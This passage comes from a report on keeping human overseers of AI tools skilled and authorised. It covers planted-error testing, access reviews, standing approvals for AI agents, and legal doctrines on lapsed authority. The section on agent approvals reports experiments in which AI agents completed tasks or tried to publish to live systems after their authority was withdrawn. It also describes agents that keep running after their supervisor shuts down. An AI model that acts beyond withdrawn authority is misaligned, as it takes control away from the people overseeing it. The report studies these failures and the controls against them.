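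In Gray's 2014 study, the internists who had to renew each treated about 88 Medicare patients in the sample. At a saving of $167 per patient, that comes to about $14,700 a year per internist, roughly six times the average annual cost of renewal. But if the true saving were at the bottom of its interval and the true cost at the top of its own, the saving would be $5,600 and the cost $6,600.

The comparison is rough because the cost estimate is for a later and more expensive version of the programme than the one doctors faced in 2001, and because most of the savings would go to Medicare while doctors or their employers paid for renewal. Still, it shows that a small effect could justify the expense if each professional makes many decisions. That should hold for an overseer like Holt, who reads 5,000 scans a year, if the test makes her better at catching errors.

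### Cheating for a perfect score

Any test with large consequences gives people a reason to improve their scores without improving their work. In January 2014, the US Air Force announced that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) gives the official findings. Each officer took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders pressed everyone to score 100%, and in some cases scores alone determined who got promoted.

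Investigators eventually implicated 100 officers in the cheating, at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. The main inquiry substantiated allegations against 79 of the 88 people it reviewed. Of these, 71 had sent or received test material, three had asked for it but not received it, and five had known about the cheating but not reported it, according to Breaking Defense's *UPDATED*. Four officers at the centre of the cheating had shared material by text message, some of it as photographs. The practice may have started as early as November 2011, and it was discovered only because agents investigating drug use searched some officers' phones.

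None of the officers had needed help to pass. Lowther (2015), who had served on the investigating team, says in *A year later* that they wanted perfect scores to advance their careers and avoid punishment. This unofficial standard put pressure even on officers who were competent by the official one. An officer who knew 95% of the material would pass a 30-question test 94% of the time but get every question right only 21% of the time. Her chance of three perfect scores in a month would be about 1%, so she would fall short of the unofficial standard almost every month unless someone sent her the answers.

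Once people cheat to reach 100%, their scores depend on whether they have friends with the answers as well as on what they know. The alleged cheating on the nuclear missile officers' proficiency test would have been hard to spot from the results. Scores were among the lowest of the year in the summer when much of it is said to have taken place, according to *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating*, an Associated Press report carried by Newstalk KGVO. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 472 officers from across the missile force later retook the test and 95.6% passed, in line with earlier years. But the suspects were not allowed to take part, so the retest did not measure what they knew.

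The Air Force removed nine leaders at the base, and its commander resigned. The Air Force also stopped recording test scores and recorded only whether crew members passed or failed. It then replaced the monthly tests with an extra session in a launch-control simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. Replacing the tests would have achieved little without that protection. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ran the command responsible for the missiles, said that the existing simulator sessions had turned into evaluations. He planned a separate evaluation every 17 months, combining written tests, a simulated emergency and observation of the crew on a real shift.

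### Four ways to test an overseer

Written exams are cheap and can cover a lot of ground, and the ABIM studies suggest that their scores can predict results at work. They are limited as a test of oversight because a candidate knows that every question needs an answer, while Holt's hardest task is to notice that something is wrong when nothing has prompted her to look. ABIM's quarterly questions are also open-book, and doctors may consult AI tools while answering them. Gray, Qian and colleagues acknowledge that some might do well without learning the material. If an overseer could put her exam questions to a second AI, her score would reflect that AI's ability to find errors as well as her own.

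Simulators suit rare and dangerous events, which is why reactor operators take their annual operating test on one. A simulator can show whether a person takes the right action under stress, such as switching off a tool that has begun to fail. But simulators are expensive, people in them expect trouble, and simulators include only the failures that somebody thought to program.

Unannounced planted errors come closest to testing attention on an ordinary day. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way, by adding the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag. A hospital could add old scans, from patients whose treatment is over, to Holt's normal list, each with a wrong AI score. This would address most of AESIA's concern about planting errors in live use, since no current patient's treatment would depend on the scan. Someone would still have to intercept her report, or a doctor might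 rush to treat a bleed that has already healed. If the old scans have unusual file names, staff will also soon learn to recognise them.

The last option is to review real decisions continuously, as US clinics must do with mammography readers. This is the most realistic option, but the reviewer has to find out what the right answer was, and for a missed bleed that may take weeks or never happen. Review also tends to rely on colleagues' opinions, which can be poor evidence. ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* describes a study of newly trained doctors in which higher exam scores were associated with fewer deaths and readmissions, while higher ratings from supervisors were not, even when the ratings were supposed to measure medical knowledge. ABIM sells exams and so has an interest in this result, but it is still a reason to worry about re-certifying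 overseers based on a manager's opinion.

Planted errors deserve the most weight in Holt's case because they test the skill she is most likely to lose without noticing. A short written test could check that she understands each update to the tool, and an occasional simulation could check that she still knows how to shut it down.

### How many planted errors are enough

Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors to distinguish a good overseer, who catches 90% of them, from a weak one, who catches 70%. If each catch is independent of the others, the good overseer finds all 20 with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, and the weak one with probability 0.7²⁰, or less than 0.1%. A perfect score would be excellent evidence of skill, but requiring one would fail 88% of good overseers and recreate the conditions at Malmstrom.

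A lower pass mark is fairer but lets some weak overseers through. The table gives a reasonable pass mark for tests of different lengths.

| Planted errors | Catches needed to pass | Good overseers who fail | Weak overseers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 41% | 17% |
| 10 | 9 | 26% | 15% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 50 | 41 | 2% | 4% |

A test of five or ten cases is nearly useless for deciding anyone's career. Even 20 cases leave a lot of doubt. If Holt catches 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so she could belong to either group of overseers. A test of 50 cases separates the two groups well, although it would still not reliably distinguish someone who catches 90% from someone who catches 85%.

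Given these error rates, a first failure should lead to more practice and another test, and only repeated failure should lead to removal from the job. Suppose ten of 100 overseers are weak. On the 20-case test, about nine of the weak overseers would fail, but so would 12 of the 90 good ones, so most of the people who failed would be good at their jobs. If everyone who failed took a second test of 20 new cases, about eight weak overseers and fewer than two good ones would fail both.

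The hospital also has to count false alarms. An overseer who rejected every AI output would catch all the planted errors but be useless, so the test must include many scans that the tool got right.

Fifty planted scans a year, about one a week, would add only 1% to Holt's reading. Spreading them out keeps them unpredictable but delays the result. If she caught 90% of them through September and 70% after that, she would finish the year with about 43 out of 50 and pass. To see the decline, the hospital would have to look at the last three months separately, and it would be judging her on about a dozen cases.

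## Authority that ends when people move or delegations go out of date

An overseer can lose her authority without losing any skill, and a re-certification test would not detect the lapse. For example, when Holt's appointment ends in December and a colleague, Dr Tomas Lind, takes over the haemorrhage tool, Holt still reads scans as well as she did in November.

An overseer's authority also ends when she resigns or transfers, when a reorganisation abolishes her post, when the colleague she was covering for comes back, or when a manager withdraws a power he delegated to her. Some of these events are much easier to miss than others. A resignation stops a salary, so the payroll office will notice. A transfer within a hospital may change only a line in the staff directory, and the end of a fortnight's holiday cover may leave no record.

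### Three parts of one authority

Holt's authority over the tool had three parts. Her legal power came from the medical director, who delegated to her the right to suspend clinical systems. Her job assignment put her on the rota, so alerts reached her and colleagues expected her to act. Her computer permission let her account switch the tool off. Different offices track these parts, and any one of them can remain in place after the others have ended.

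| What has ended | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Legal power, permission | Holt changes jobs ten months into a two-year delegation. She could lawfully switch off the tool, but the alerts now go to someone else. |
| Legal power | Assignment, permission | The director withdraws the delegation by email and nobody changes the rota. The ward obeys an order that Holt has no right to give. |
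| Legal power, assignment | Permission | A year after Holt left the role, her account can still switch off the tool. |
| Permission | Legal power, assignment | The IT department disables Holt's account by mistake. She is on duty, sees a dangerous fault and cannot stop the tool. |

For oversight, a missing permission may be worse than a leftover one, because it leaves a competent and authorised person unable to protect patients. Security staff worry most about leftover permissions, which a thief or a resentful former employee could use.

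An outside body can sometimes catch a mismatch. For example, the US nuclear regulator can do so when a plant notifies it that an operator has been reassigned. Article 26(2) of the AI Act doesn't require such a notice about Holt, so the hospital has to rely on its own controls.

### Controls on accounts and transfers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, publishes a widely used catalogue of such controls, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The catalogue's latest release, from August 2025, did not change the controls on accounts and transfers.

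The account control, AC-2, requires an organisation to notify account managers when a user leaves or transfers, and to review accounts periodically. The transfer control, PS-5, requires it to confirm which access rights a reassigned person still needs and to change the rest. However, NIST leaves every deadline and review interval blank for each organisation to fill in. A hospital that set a six-month deadline for acting on transfers could follow its own rule while Holt kept her access until June.

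PS-5 also covers only permanent or extended moves, so it doesn't apply to two weeks of cover. For short assignments, NIST's controls provide for temporary accounts that the system disables automatically after a set period. This works if the covering doctor gets a separate temporary account. The IT department might instead add the stop permission to her ordinary account, which probably has no end date.

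Organisations can keep permissions up to date in four main ways. In a periodic review, managers go through existing permissions and decide which to keep. This is slow, but it can catch what other methods miss. Removing permissions when someone transfers is timely, but it depends on the personnel office telling the IT department. A permission for one task, such as putting a tool into test mode for an afternoon, doesn't have to be removed later, but somebody has to be available to grant it, so it suits planned work better than an emergency stop. Credentials that expire by default end even if nobody notices that the holder has moved, but a holder who is still needed also loses access if nobody renews them.

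### Reviews that keep almost everything

Reviewers remove very few permissions. Groll (2025) describes a quarterly review at a European company with more than 15,000 employees, in which 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make, or about 84 each. They kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and left 4.8% undecided.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experienced specialists what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive, and their estimates averaged 22.8%. If that share applied to Groll's company, its reviewers removed only about one excessive permission in 19. The comparison is loose, because the specialists were guessing about organisations in general, and a company that reviews every quarter should have fewer excessive permissions left to remove. Its low removal rate could also mean that most permissions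 were correct.

Groll and his co-workers also looked for individual mistakes by training an algorithm on the reviewers' choices and applying it to 36,181 decisions about one large application. It flagged 33 approvals, and company experts agreed that 30 of them were wrong. The researchers had set the algorithm to flag only the most doubtful cases, so the number of errors was probably much higher. In one case, a manager who knew that two employees had left the company marked their permissions for removal, but a system administrator who didn't know they had left approved four of their other permissions.

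Reviewers also have an incentive to approve. Baumer and colleagues point out that if a manager wrongly removes a permission, someone complains the same day and the manager gets the blame. A wrong approval goes unnoticed, and everyone who approved the permission before shares the responsibility.

Baumer and colleagues tested whether a different default would help by giving 102 students 160 permissions each to review in an invented marketing department. Half of the permissions were excessive. With no answer selected in advance, participants kept 57.8% of the permissions, and about a fifth of those they kept were excessive. When the software preselected "reject", they kept 51.8%, but their decisions were no more accurate. They removed more needed permissions but no more of the excessive ones. Preselected answers saved time, so a hospital might still want them, but it should not expect better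 reviews.

Audits show that US agencies also often fail to remove access when people leave or transfer. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general examined Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems hold biometric and law-enforcement data. According to ExecutiveGov, 17% of employees who had moved to new positions within CBP kept access they no longer needed. CBP had also failed to disable 20% of the sampled employee accounts promptly after their holders left, and could not show that it had carried out the required periodic reviews.

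At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, 23 of 52 staff who had work access on their own devices kept it after leaving, MeriTalk reports. The IRS removed the access the day after auditors raised the problem, and had evidence that none of the 23 had used it after leaving. The quick fix suggests that removing access was easy and that nobody had been prompted to do it.

### How outdated a list becomes

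Suppose a group of hospitals keeps a list of the people who oversee its AI tools, and the list is correct on the day of a check. If people leave their roles at a constant rate r per year, the share still in post after t years is exp(−rt), so the outdated share is 1 − exp(−rt). To find the average between checks that are T years apart, integrate the outdated share from 0 to T and divide by T:

average outdated share = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − exp(−rt)) dt = 1 − (1 − exp(−rT))/(rT).

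At r = 0.2, about 18% of overseers leave in a year, and the average outdated share of the list is 9.4% with yearly checks and 2.5% with quarterly checks. When rT is small, the formula is close to rT/2, because someone who leaves between checks stays on the list for about half the interval on average. The outdated share grows until the next check, so a list that the hospitals correct yearly is about 18% wrong the day before they correct it.

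The formula assumes that people leave independently, that names are added or removed only at checks, and that each check finds every outdated name. If the hospitals add each successor at once but still remove old names only at checks, the yearly figure falls slightly, to 8.8%.

The assumption that reviewers catch every outdated name matters most. If they miss some, outdated names accumulate until each check removes as many as have appeared since the last one. The table shows the long-run average at r = 0.2 for a list of constant size, assuming every outdated name has the same chance of being missed at each check.

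| Checks | Reviewers catch every outdated name | They miss half | They miss nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 9.4% | 23% | 66% |
| Quarterly | 2.5% | 7% | 32% |
| Monthly | 0.8% | 2.4% | 14% |

A careful yearly check therefore works better than a careless monthly one, and combining it with immediate removal would work better still. If the hospitals removed 83% of leavers immediately, the rate implied by CBP's record on transfers, and caught the rest in the yearly check, the average would be 1.7%.

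Real lists can be as inaccurate as these figures suggest. In April 2023 the IRS listed 18,454 contractor staff as active, but 10% should have been listed as separated, according to The Washington Times (2024). Thirteen still had network access, and 12 of those could open sensitive taxpayer files. The 10% figure is close to 9.4% only by coincidence, since the contractors' leaving rate and the interval between checks are unknown.

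Many people can also leave at once. Between January 2025 and January 2026, about 30% of the IRS workforce left or accepted an offer to leave, according to the *Snapshot Report* on its staffing. If 30% of the hospitals' overseers left in the week after a yearly check, 30% of the list would be wrong for almost the whole year. A reorganisation or a round of redundancies should therefore prompt an immediate check. Either can also remove both an overseer and her deputy, so a second name on the list gives less protection than it seems.

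### Standing approvals for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions in other software, often under an approval that a person gave once. Suppose that in March, Holt lets an agent adjust the haemorrhage tool's alert threshold within a narrow range whenever false alarms rise. After she leaves the role in December, the agent still uses her approval every day to adjust the threshold, whereas her leftover login does harm only if somebody uses it.

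*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) calls this problem "overextension of delegated authority", in which a grant stays available after its original conditions have changed, and nobody renews, narrows or revokes it. If the hospitals had 200 such approvals, checked them yearly and lost overseers at r = 0.2, an average of about 19 would come from someone who had moved. If agents used each approval 50 times a day, they would take about 940 actions a day on outdated approvals.

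A hospital that reconsidered approvals only when it updated an agent would miss Holt's move. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that authority can become inappropriate without any change to the agent. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, consider the opposite case, in which an agent acquires new skills and tools after a user has approved it. They propose a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority, which no evidence the agent produces can raise.

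*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested whether agents running on five models would check that their approval was still valid. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each task, the experiment withdrew the approval or altered something it depended on. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others it received a notice, and in the rest it had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each agent completed the task without authority.

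| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The stronger models nearly always stopped when they received a notice, but only GPT-5.6 Sol consistently used the status tool. The silent condition is closest to Holt's case, because no one would think to tell a threshold-adjusting agent that a radiologist had changed jobs. The problem would not show up in ordinary success scores either. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, the official scorer gave full credit for changes that agents made after losing their authority.

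Santos-Grueiro therefore moves the check from the agent to the service that carries out the action. Just before the change takes effect, the service looks for at least one complete and current approval for that exact action, and refuses if there is none. In coding tasks, three of the agents tried to publish to a live system after losing permission. A service without the check let all 12 attempts through, while the service with it blocked all 12. In 11 of the 12 blocked cases, the agent then published to a test system, for which it had separate permission. The instructions had named this fallback, so the agent could continue working after a refusal.

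The service can check only the conditions that somebody has written down. If Holt's approval does not depend on her still being the overseer, it will pass the check for years after she leaves. NIST plans to adapt its controls to AI agents, but by October 2026 it had released only an outline for predictive AI, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.)

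### Handing an approval to a successor

A record of a standing approval should let a stranger decide whether it still holds. Holt's might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approved by | Dr Mira Holt, as overseer of the haemorrhage tool |
| Source of her power | Medical director's delegation of 2 January |
| Agent | Threshold agent, version 3 |
| Permitted action | Move the alert threshold by up to two points, at most once a day |
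| Ends | 31 December, or when Holt leaves the post if that is earlier |
| Who decides next | The new overseer or, if there is none, the medical director |

Most proposals cover only some of these items. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that users know which agent they are authorising, what it may do, how long its access lasts, and which actions need separate confirmation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) would link each authorisation cryptographically to the person who gave it. The hospital could then find every approval in Holt's name, but the link would not show that she had changed posts. To address this, *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority at every use against the same organisational record that governs human delegates.

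Even that record can be wrong about who is really in charge. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) describes a hypothetical company whose staff rely on one person to approve discounts, although the computer system gives that person no authority to do so. If the company configured an agent from the system's list of roles, the agent would not identify that person as the decision-maker. Before Lind takes over, someone should therefore ask the ward's staff whom they call when the tool goes wrong.

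On his first day, Lind should receive a list of Holt's standing approvals, with a summary of what each agent has recently done under them. He can confirm, narrow or withdraw each one. To confirm one, he should issue a new approval under his own delegation for the agent's current version, instead of changing the name on Holt's. Santos-Grueiro describes how a patched-up record can mislead a service that checks each fact separately. The service might combine a live approval for version 7 with the version number from a withdrawn approval for version 8. Both facts would be accurate, but no live approval would cover version 8.

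One-off approvals should not pass to Lind at all. *HGC* (2026), a proposal for companies that switch agent providers, separates an employee's standing permission to place routine orders from a manager's approval of one large order. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the manager's approval should not apply to the changed order.

When Lind withdraws an approval, the withdrawal must also apply to tasks already under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after an organization such as the hospital shuts down the agent supervising them. It recommends that a withdrawal interrupt running agents, because a check at the start of a long task can't detect a later withdrawal.

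Ending authority is harder when departments share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that keeps access to a shared agent open as long as one independent authorisation remains valid. That makes sense when Holt moves and a second department still needs the agent. But it would be dangerous if Lind withdrew his approval because the agent had been setting the threshold badly, since the other department's approval would keep it running. A withdrawal for safety reasons should suspend the agent for everyone until somebody has investigated.

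### When expiry leaves nobody able to intervene

Default expiry is fairly safe for powers that let an AI system do more. If Holt's approval of the threshold agent expires before Lind renews it, the threshold stays where it is and the ward gets some extra false alarms. Default expiry is much less safe for the power to stop a system. If Holt's stop permission expires on 31 December and Lind's starts on 9 January, the tool runs for eight days and no overseer can switch it off.

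The simplest remedy is to keep one person's permission in force until their successor's begins. Holt would keep the power to stop the tool until Lind had logged in and tested his own access, for up to perhaps 30 days. Her legal delegation would have to last equally long, or she would be able to stop the tool without being authorized to do so. If no successor was in place by the end of that period, the hospital would suspend the tool and read scans without it, which would require keeping enough radiologists to do the work. Hospitals with several overseers should also stagger their expiry dates so that people appointed on the same day don't all lose access at once.

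NIST exempts rarely used "accounts of last resort" from automatic disabling, so that somebody can still get in when normal access fails. But an account that never expires is also useful to an intruder. FedScoop reports that all of CBP's more than 76,000 network users had access to one highly privileged account, which would have let any of them change passwords and security settings. A hospital can reduce the danger by letting its last-resort account stop the tool but not restart or alter it. An intruder could then interrupt the service but could not make the tool miss bleeds.

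## Whether decisions made after a lapse still count

Suppose Holt's appointment ends in December, nobody replaces her, and she goes on giving orders about the haemorrhage tool until an auditor reads her file in April. Much of what she did needs no legal backing. A bleed she spotted in February was real even though her appointment had ended, just as the fuel at San Onofre stayed where the crew had put it under a supervisor with an inactive licence. Other decisions, such as a court judgment or an order to hold a patient in hospital against her will, have effect only because the person making them has the legal power to do so.

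The law can treat a decision made after someone's authority has lapsed as void, or let it stand. Voiding it helps enforce the time limit, because employers have little reason to check expiry dates if their staff's decisions always stand. It also protects the person affected, who was promised a decision by somebody entitled to make it. But other people will have relied on the decision, usually with no way of knowing about the defect. If a judge's appointment were found to be invalid after he had served for five years, voiding all his decisions would reopen every divorce and debt case he had decided.

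### Officials in appearance

English and American courts often avoid that result through the de facto officer doctrine, under which the acts of a person who appears to hold an office can stand even if her legal title to it is defective. The US Supreme Court gave the standard reasons in *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886). Members of the public cannot investigate the title of every official they deal with, and endless confusion would follow if anyone could dispute an official's title in any proceeding.

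The *Norton* opinion quotes a list from an older Connecticut case, *State v. Carroll*, of the situations in which the doctrine applies:

- The official has no known appointment, but people have long treated her as the office-holder.
- She has a valid appointment but has missed a condition, such as taking an oath.
- Her appointment is void because she was ineligible or the appointing body lacked the power, and the public does not know this.
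- She was appointed under a law that a court later finds unconstitutional.

The list does not mention expired terms. An official who stays on after her term ends, while everyone carries on as before, probably fits the first description.

The bondholder in *Norton* still lost. A Tennessee law of 1867 had replaced Shelby County's governing court with a board of commissioners, which issued bonds to pay for railway shares. The state's supreme court then held the law unconstitutional. The bondholder argued that the commissioners had at least been de facto officers, but the US Supreme Court held that nobody can be even a de facto officer of an office that never lawfully existed. The county had paid interest on the bonds for years, but this did not make them valid, because only a body that could make a decision itself can ratify it. By 1870, a new state constitution required the consent of three-quarters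 of the voters for such a decision.

Whether a decision stands can also depend on when someone objects to it. In *Ryder v. United States* (1995), a member of the Coast Guard appealed against his conviction for drug offences to a three-judge military panel. A government lawyer had appointed two of the judges, both civilians, without the constitutional power to do so. Because the defendant objected while his case was still in progress, the US Supreme Court unanimously gave him a new hearing before a properly appointed panel. The Court reasoned that otherwise nobody would have a reason to challenge a doubtful appointment.

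The *Ryder* opinion contrasts this with *Ball v. United States* (1891), in which a judge from Louisiana was sitting in Texas in place of a sick colleague. The colleague died, and the visiting judge then sentenced Ball, who objected only later. The sentence stood. The US Supreme Court also distinguished the two cases by the type of defect, since Ball challenged the assignment of a judge who already held a valid appointment, while Ryder claimed a breach of the Constitution's rules on appointment. In 2003 the Court again refused to apply the doctrine, this time to an appeal panel that included a judge from a territorial court.

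### What the official knew

The English courts have looked more closely at the official's state of mind. *Coppard v Customs and Excise*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 2003, began when Edgar Coppard sued the customs authority in the High Court for making him bankrupt in breach of an agreement. Judge Richard Seymour awarded him £2. Coppard then discovered that the judge had authority to hear technology and construction cases but not cases like his. The Lord Chancellor's department routinely gave such judges the wider authority but had forgotten to do so for Seymour.

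The Court of Appeal upheld the judgment. Seymour was well qualified and had believed that his appointment covered the case, as had everyone else. The doctrine protects someone who merely neglected to find out whether he had authority, but not someone who knew that he lacked it or deliberately ignored an obvious defect.

In an earlier case, a judge had asked what would happen if a court usher took the bench and everyone went along with it. Under the *Coppard* judgment, his rulings would be void, because an usher would nearly always know that he was not a judge. The court left open the very unusual case of an incompetent person who sincerely believes that he has authority.

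Coppard also argued that Seymour was not a tribunal "established by law", which the European Convention on Human Rights requires. The court held that the doctrine gives the judge himself lawful authority. If the doctrine had saved only the judgment, Coppard would still have had a ruling from an unlawful tribunal. The holding was a bold step because earlier authorities described the doctrine as validating acts. The court conceded that it might have decided differently if the Convention had required a tribunal "previously" established by law.

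Under the *Coppard* test, Holt's orders would stand if she had not noticed that her appointment was over, but not if she had read the reminder and ignored it. That makes sense for a judge whose rulings bind strangers, but it gives an overseer little reason to check when her appointment ends. The hospital can give her a reason by disciplining her for carelessness while letting her decisions stand.

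The doctrine belongs to public law, so it might not cover a private hospital. A court would more likely ask whether the hospital had presented Holt to outsiders as having authority. If it had, the hospital usually could not disown what she did.

### The doctors whom nobody had properly approved

In October 2012 the British government learned that a defect of this kind might affect the detention of thousands of psychiatric patients. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, detaining someone normally required recommendations from two doctors and the involvement of an approved professional, usually a social worker. One of the doctors had to be specially approved. The health secretary had the power to approve doctors and in 2002 lawfully delegated it to regional bodies called strategic health authorities.

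By 2012 there were ten of these authorities, and four of them had passed the power on to the trusts that ran local mental health services. The explanatory notes to the *Mental Health (Approval Functions) Act 2012* state that the four authorities had no legal power to do so. UK Parliament's *Lords considers Mental Health (Approval Functions) Bill* (2012) reports that, according to the health minister Earl Howe, panels in the trusts could have advised on each doctor, but the authority itself had to make the decision.

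The arrangement lasted up to ten years before anyone noticed the problem. According to Hansard (2012), the official record of parliamentary debates, it came to light because a panel in Yorkshire refused to approve one doctor and he challenged the refusal. He later dropped his appeal, but lawyers who looked at his arguments realised the panel might have had no power to approve anybody. The authorities told the Department of Health on 22 October.

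By then about 2,000 doctors lacked proper approval, and they had helped detain between 4,000 and 5,000 people who were still in hospital. A later count came to 4,117 patients. Neither patient count includes people these doctors had helped detain since 2002 but whose detention had ended.

The four authorities properly approved all the doctors within days, which solved the problem for future detentions. The government's senior legal adviser thought there were good arguments that past detentions were lawful anyway, but recommended removing all doubt. Ministers considered and rejected reassessing every patient, because the law would have allowed only 72 hours. That would have meant reassessing about 57 patients an hour, day and night, with two doctors and a social worker for each.

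Parliament passed an emergency law on 31 October, nine days after the department first heard of the problem. The *Mental Health (Approval Functions) Act 2012* treats anyone who had purported to approve a doctor before that date as having had the power to do so "for all purposes". Patients could no longer challenge their detention by arguing that their doctor's approval was invalid, though they could still challenge it on other grounds, such as never having been ill enough to detain.

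The case for the Act is strong. The doctors were qualified and had acted in good faith, and the missing step was a signature from the right body. Mass reassessment would have frightened vulnerable people and taken staff away from other patients. Lord Williamson, who normally opposed retrospective laws, supported this one for those reasons.

The patients' rights objection starts from the fact that detained people are protected mainly by procedure. The European Convention allows detention only under a procedure prescribed by law, and these patients may not have had one. After the state had locked them up, Parliament took away their chance to argue the point in court and gave them nothing in return. Lord Hunt, for the opposition, backed the bill but worried about the precedent for people's rights, and said that such laws should not become "a convenient means of correcting administrative failures".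 He also took the vague patient numbers as a sign that nobody had yet reviewed the cases individually. Ministers therefore did not yet know exactly who the patients were when they assured Parliament that none had suffered.

The patients may not have lost much money. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court had held in *Lumba*, a case about immigration detention, that people whom the government could and would have detained lawfully anyway should receive only nominal damages. But a declaration that the state detained someone unlawfully can matter to that person even if the damages are only £1.

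The Act was probably justified for the patients then in hospital, but it went further than it needed to. The known problem concerned four regions since 2002, while the Act covers approvals anywhere since 1983, including mistakes that nobody had found. It also has no equivalent of the *Coppard* test, so, read literally, it protects a person who knew that he had no power to approve anyone.

A narrower law could have validated each detention only until its next renewal. Long-term detention at the time lasted six months before its first renewal and at most a year between later ones, so properly approved doctors would have had to reassess most cases over the following twelve months instead of in three days.

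### A law that voids what temporary officials do

The US Congress chose the opposite remedy in the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998. The Act determines who may temporarily fill federal agency posts that need the Senate's approval, and for how long. An acting official can normally serve for 210 days after the vacancy arises, or 300 at the start of a presidency, with extra time while the Senate considers a nominee. If someone serves outside these rules, any attempt to perform the duties of the office has "no force or effect", as the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2022) explains.

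In the 1998 Act, Congress also barred anyone from later ratifying an act that the statute makes void. The D.C. Circuit's *SW General, Inc. v. NLRB* (2015) describes an earlier case, *Doolin*, in which the same court did not need to decide whether an acting director had been entitled to his post, because a properly appointed successor had approved his decision. If a government could always rely on such approval, it would have little to fear from overstaying a time limit.

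The penalty is severe but narrow, because it applies only to duties that a statute or regulation assigns to that officer alone. If the officer could have delegated a task, someone else can do it as a delegate, and the government can argue that an unlawfully serving official was doing so. *Void Where Not Prohibited*, an essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation, adds that the Act gives people harmed by a void act no workable way to claim a remedy.

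Courts can still use the Act against people who run agencies without a proper appointment. In *Widakuswara v. Lake* (2026), a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Kari Lake could not serve as acting head of the US Agency for Global Media. The ruling covers service "de jure or de facto", so she could not rely on having done the job in practice.

### Prosecutors who outstayed 120 days

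Since 2025 the main disputes have been about US attorneys, the chief federal prosecutors of their districts. The attorney general can appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose one. The Trump administration tried several ways to keep its own choices in place longer.

Sigal Chattah became interim US attorney for Nevada in April 2025. Just before her 120-day term ended, she resigned and the administration made her first assistant in the same office (Sutherland, *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight*, 2026). Under the Vacancies Act, a first assistant can generally become acting head. An appeals court upheld Chattah's disqualification on 17 August 2026. Days later, another appeals court ruled that John Sarcone, the top federal prosecutor in northern New York, had been serving unlawfully when he subpoenaed the office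 of Letitia James, the state's attorney general (CBS News, *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*, 2026).

Whether these officials' past decisions stood depended largely on who else had taken part. In Nevada, the trial judge barred Chattah from supervising prosecutions but let the indictments stand, because other prosecutors with valid authority had handled them. A judge in New Jersey did the same when he disqualified Alina Habba.

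In Virginia, by contrast, a judge dismissed the cases against Letitia James and the former FBI director James Comey. Lindsey Halligan had personally obtained both indictments in autumn 2025, but the judge found that the attorney general's 120 days had already run out under Halligan's predecessor. The judge also rejected the attorney general's attempt to ratify Halligan's work afterwards, reasoning that the government could otherwise send anyone off the street into a grand jury room and approve the result later. The judge's example is close to that of the English court usher.

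The dismissals left the government free to bring the charges again, but the deadline for charging Comey had passed a few days after his indictment, so a defect in the prosecutor's appointment could end his case for good. An appeals court in Richmond was due to hear the government's appeal on 15 September 2026, according to Goudsward (2026), in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases against Trump*. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reports that two of the three judges seemed to think the improper appointment invalidated the indictments. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

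The Supreme Court may soon settle the wider dispute. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* in the New York case, the Department of Justice asks whether someone who becomes first assistant after a vacancy arises can serve as acting head, and whether such a person can exercise the office's delegable powers without being acting head. If the answer to the second question is yes, the time limit will matter much less, because an official who overstays could do nearly the same job under another title. In late October 2026, a judge in Los Angeles ruled that Bill Essayli was not lawfully serving there. *Federal Judge Says US Attorney Doesn't Belong in His Position* (Charles, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court will decide the appointment dispute.

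People disagree about whether an invalid appointment should void everything the official has done. In 2024 Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed a criminal case against Donald Trump because of a defect in the special counsel's appointment. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog criticises her for applying an absolute rule and ignoring *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court found an election commission improperly appointed but left its past acts in force. The criticism is persuasive as a general point, because an absolute rule would treat a disputed criminal charge the same as a routine filing that thousands of people have relied on.

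### When a human reviewer does not count

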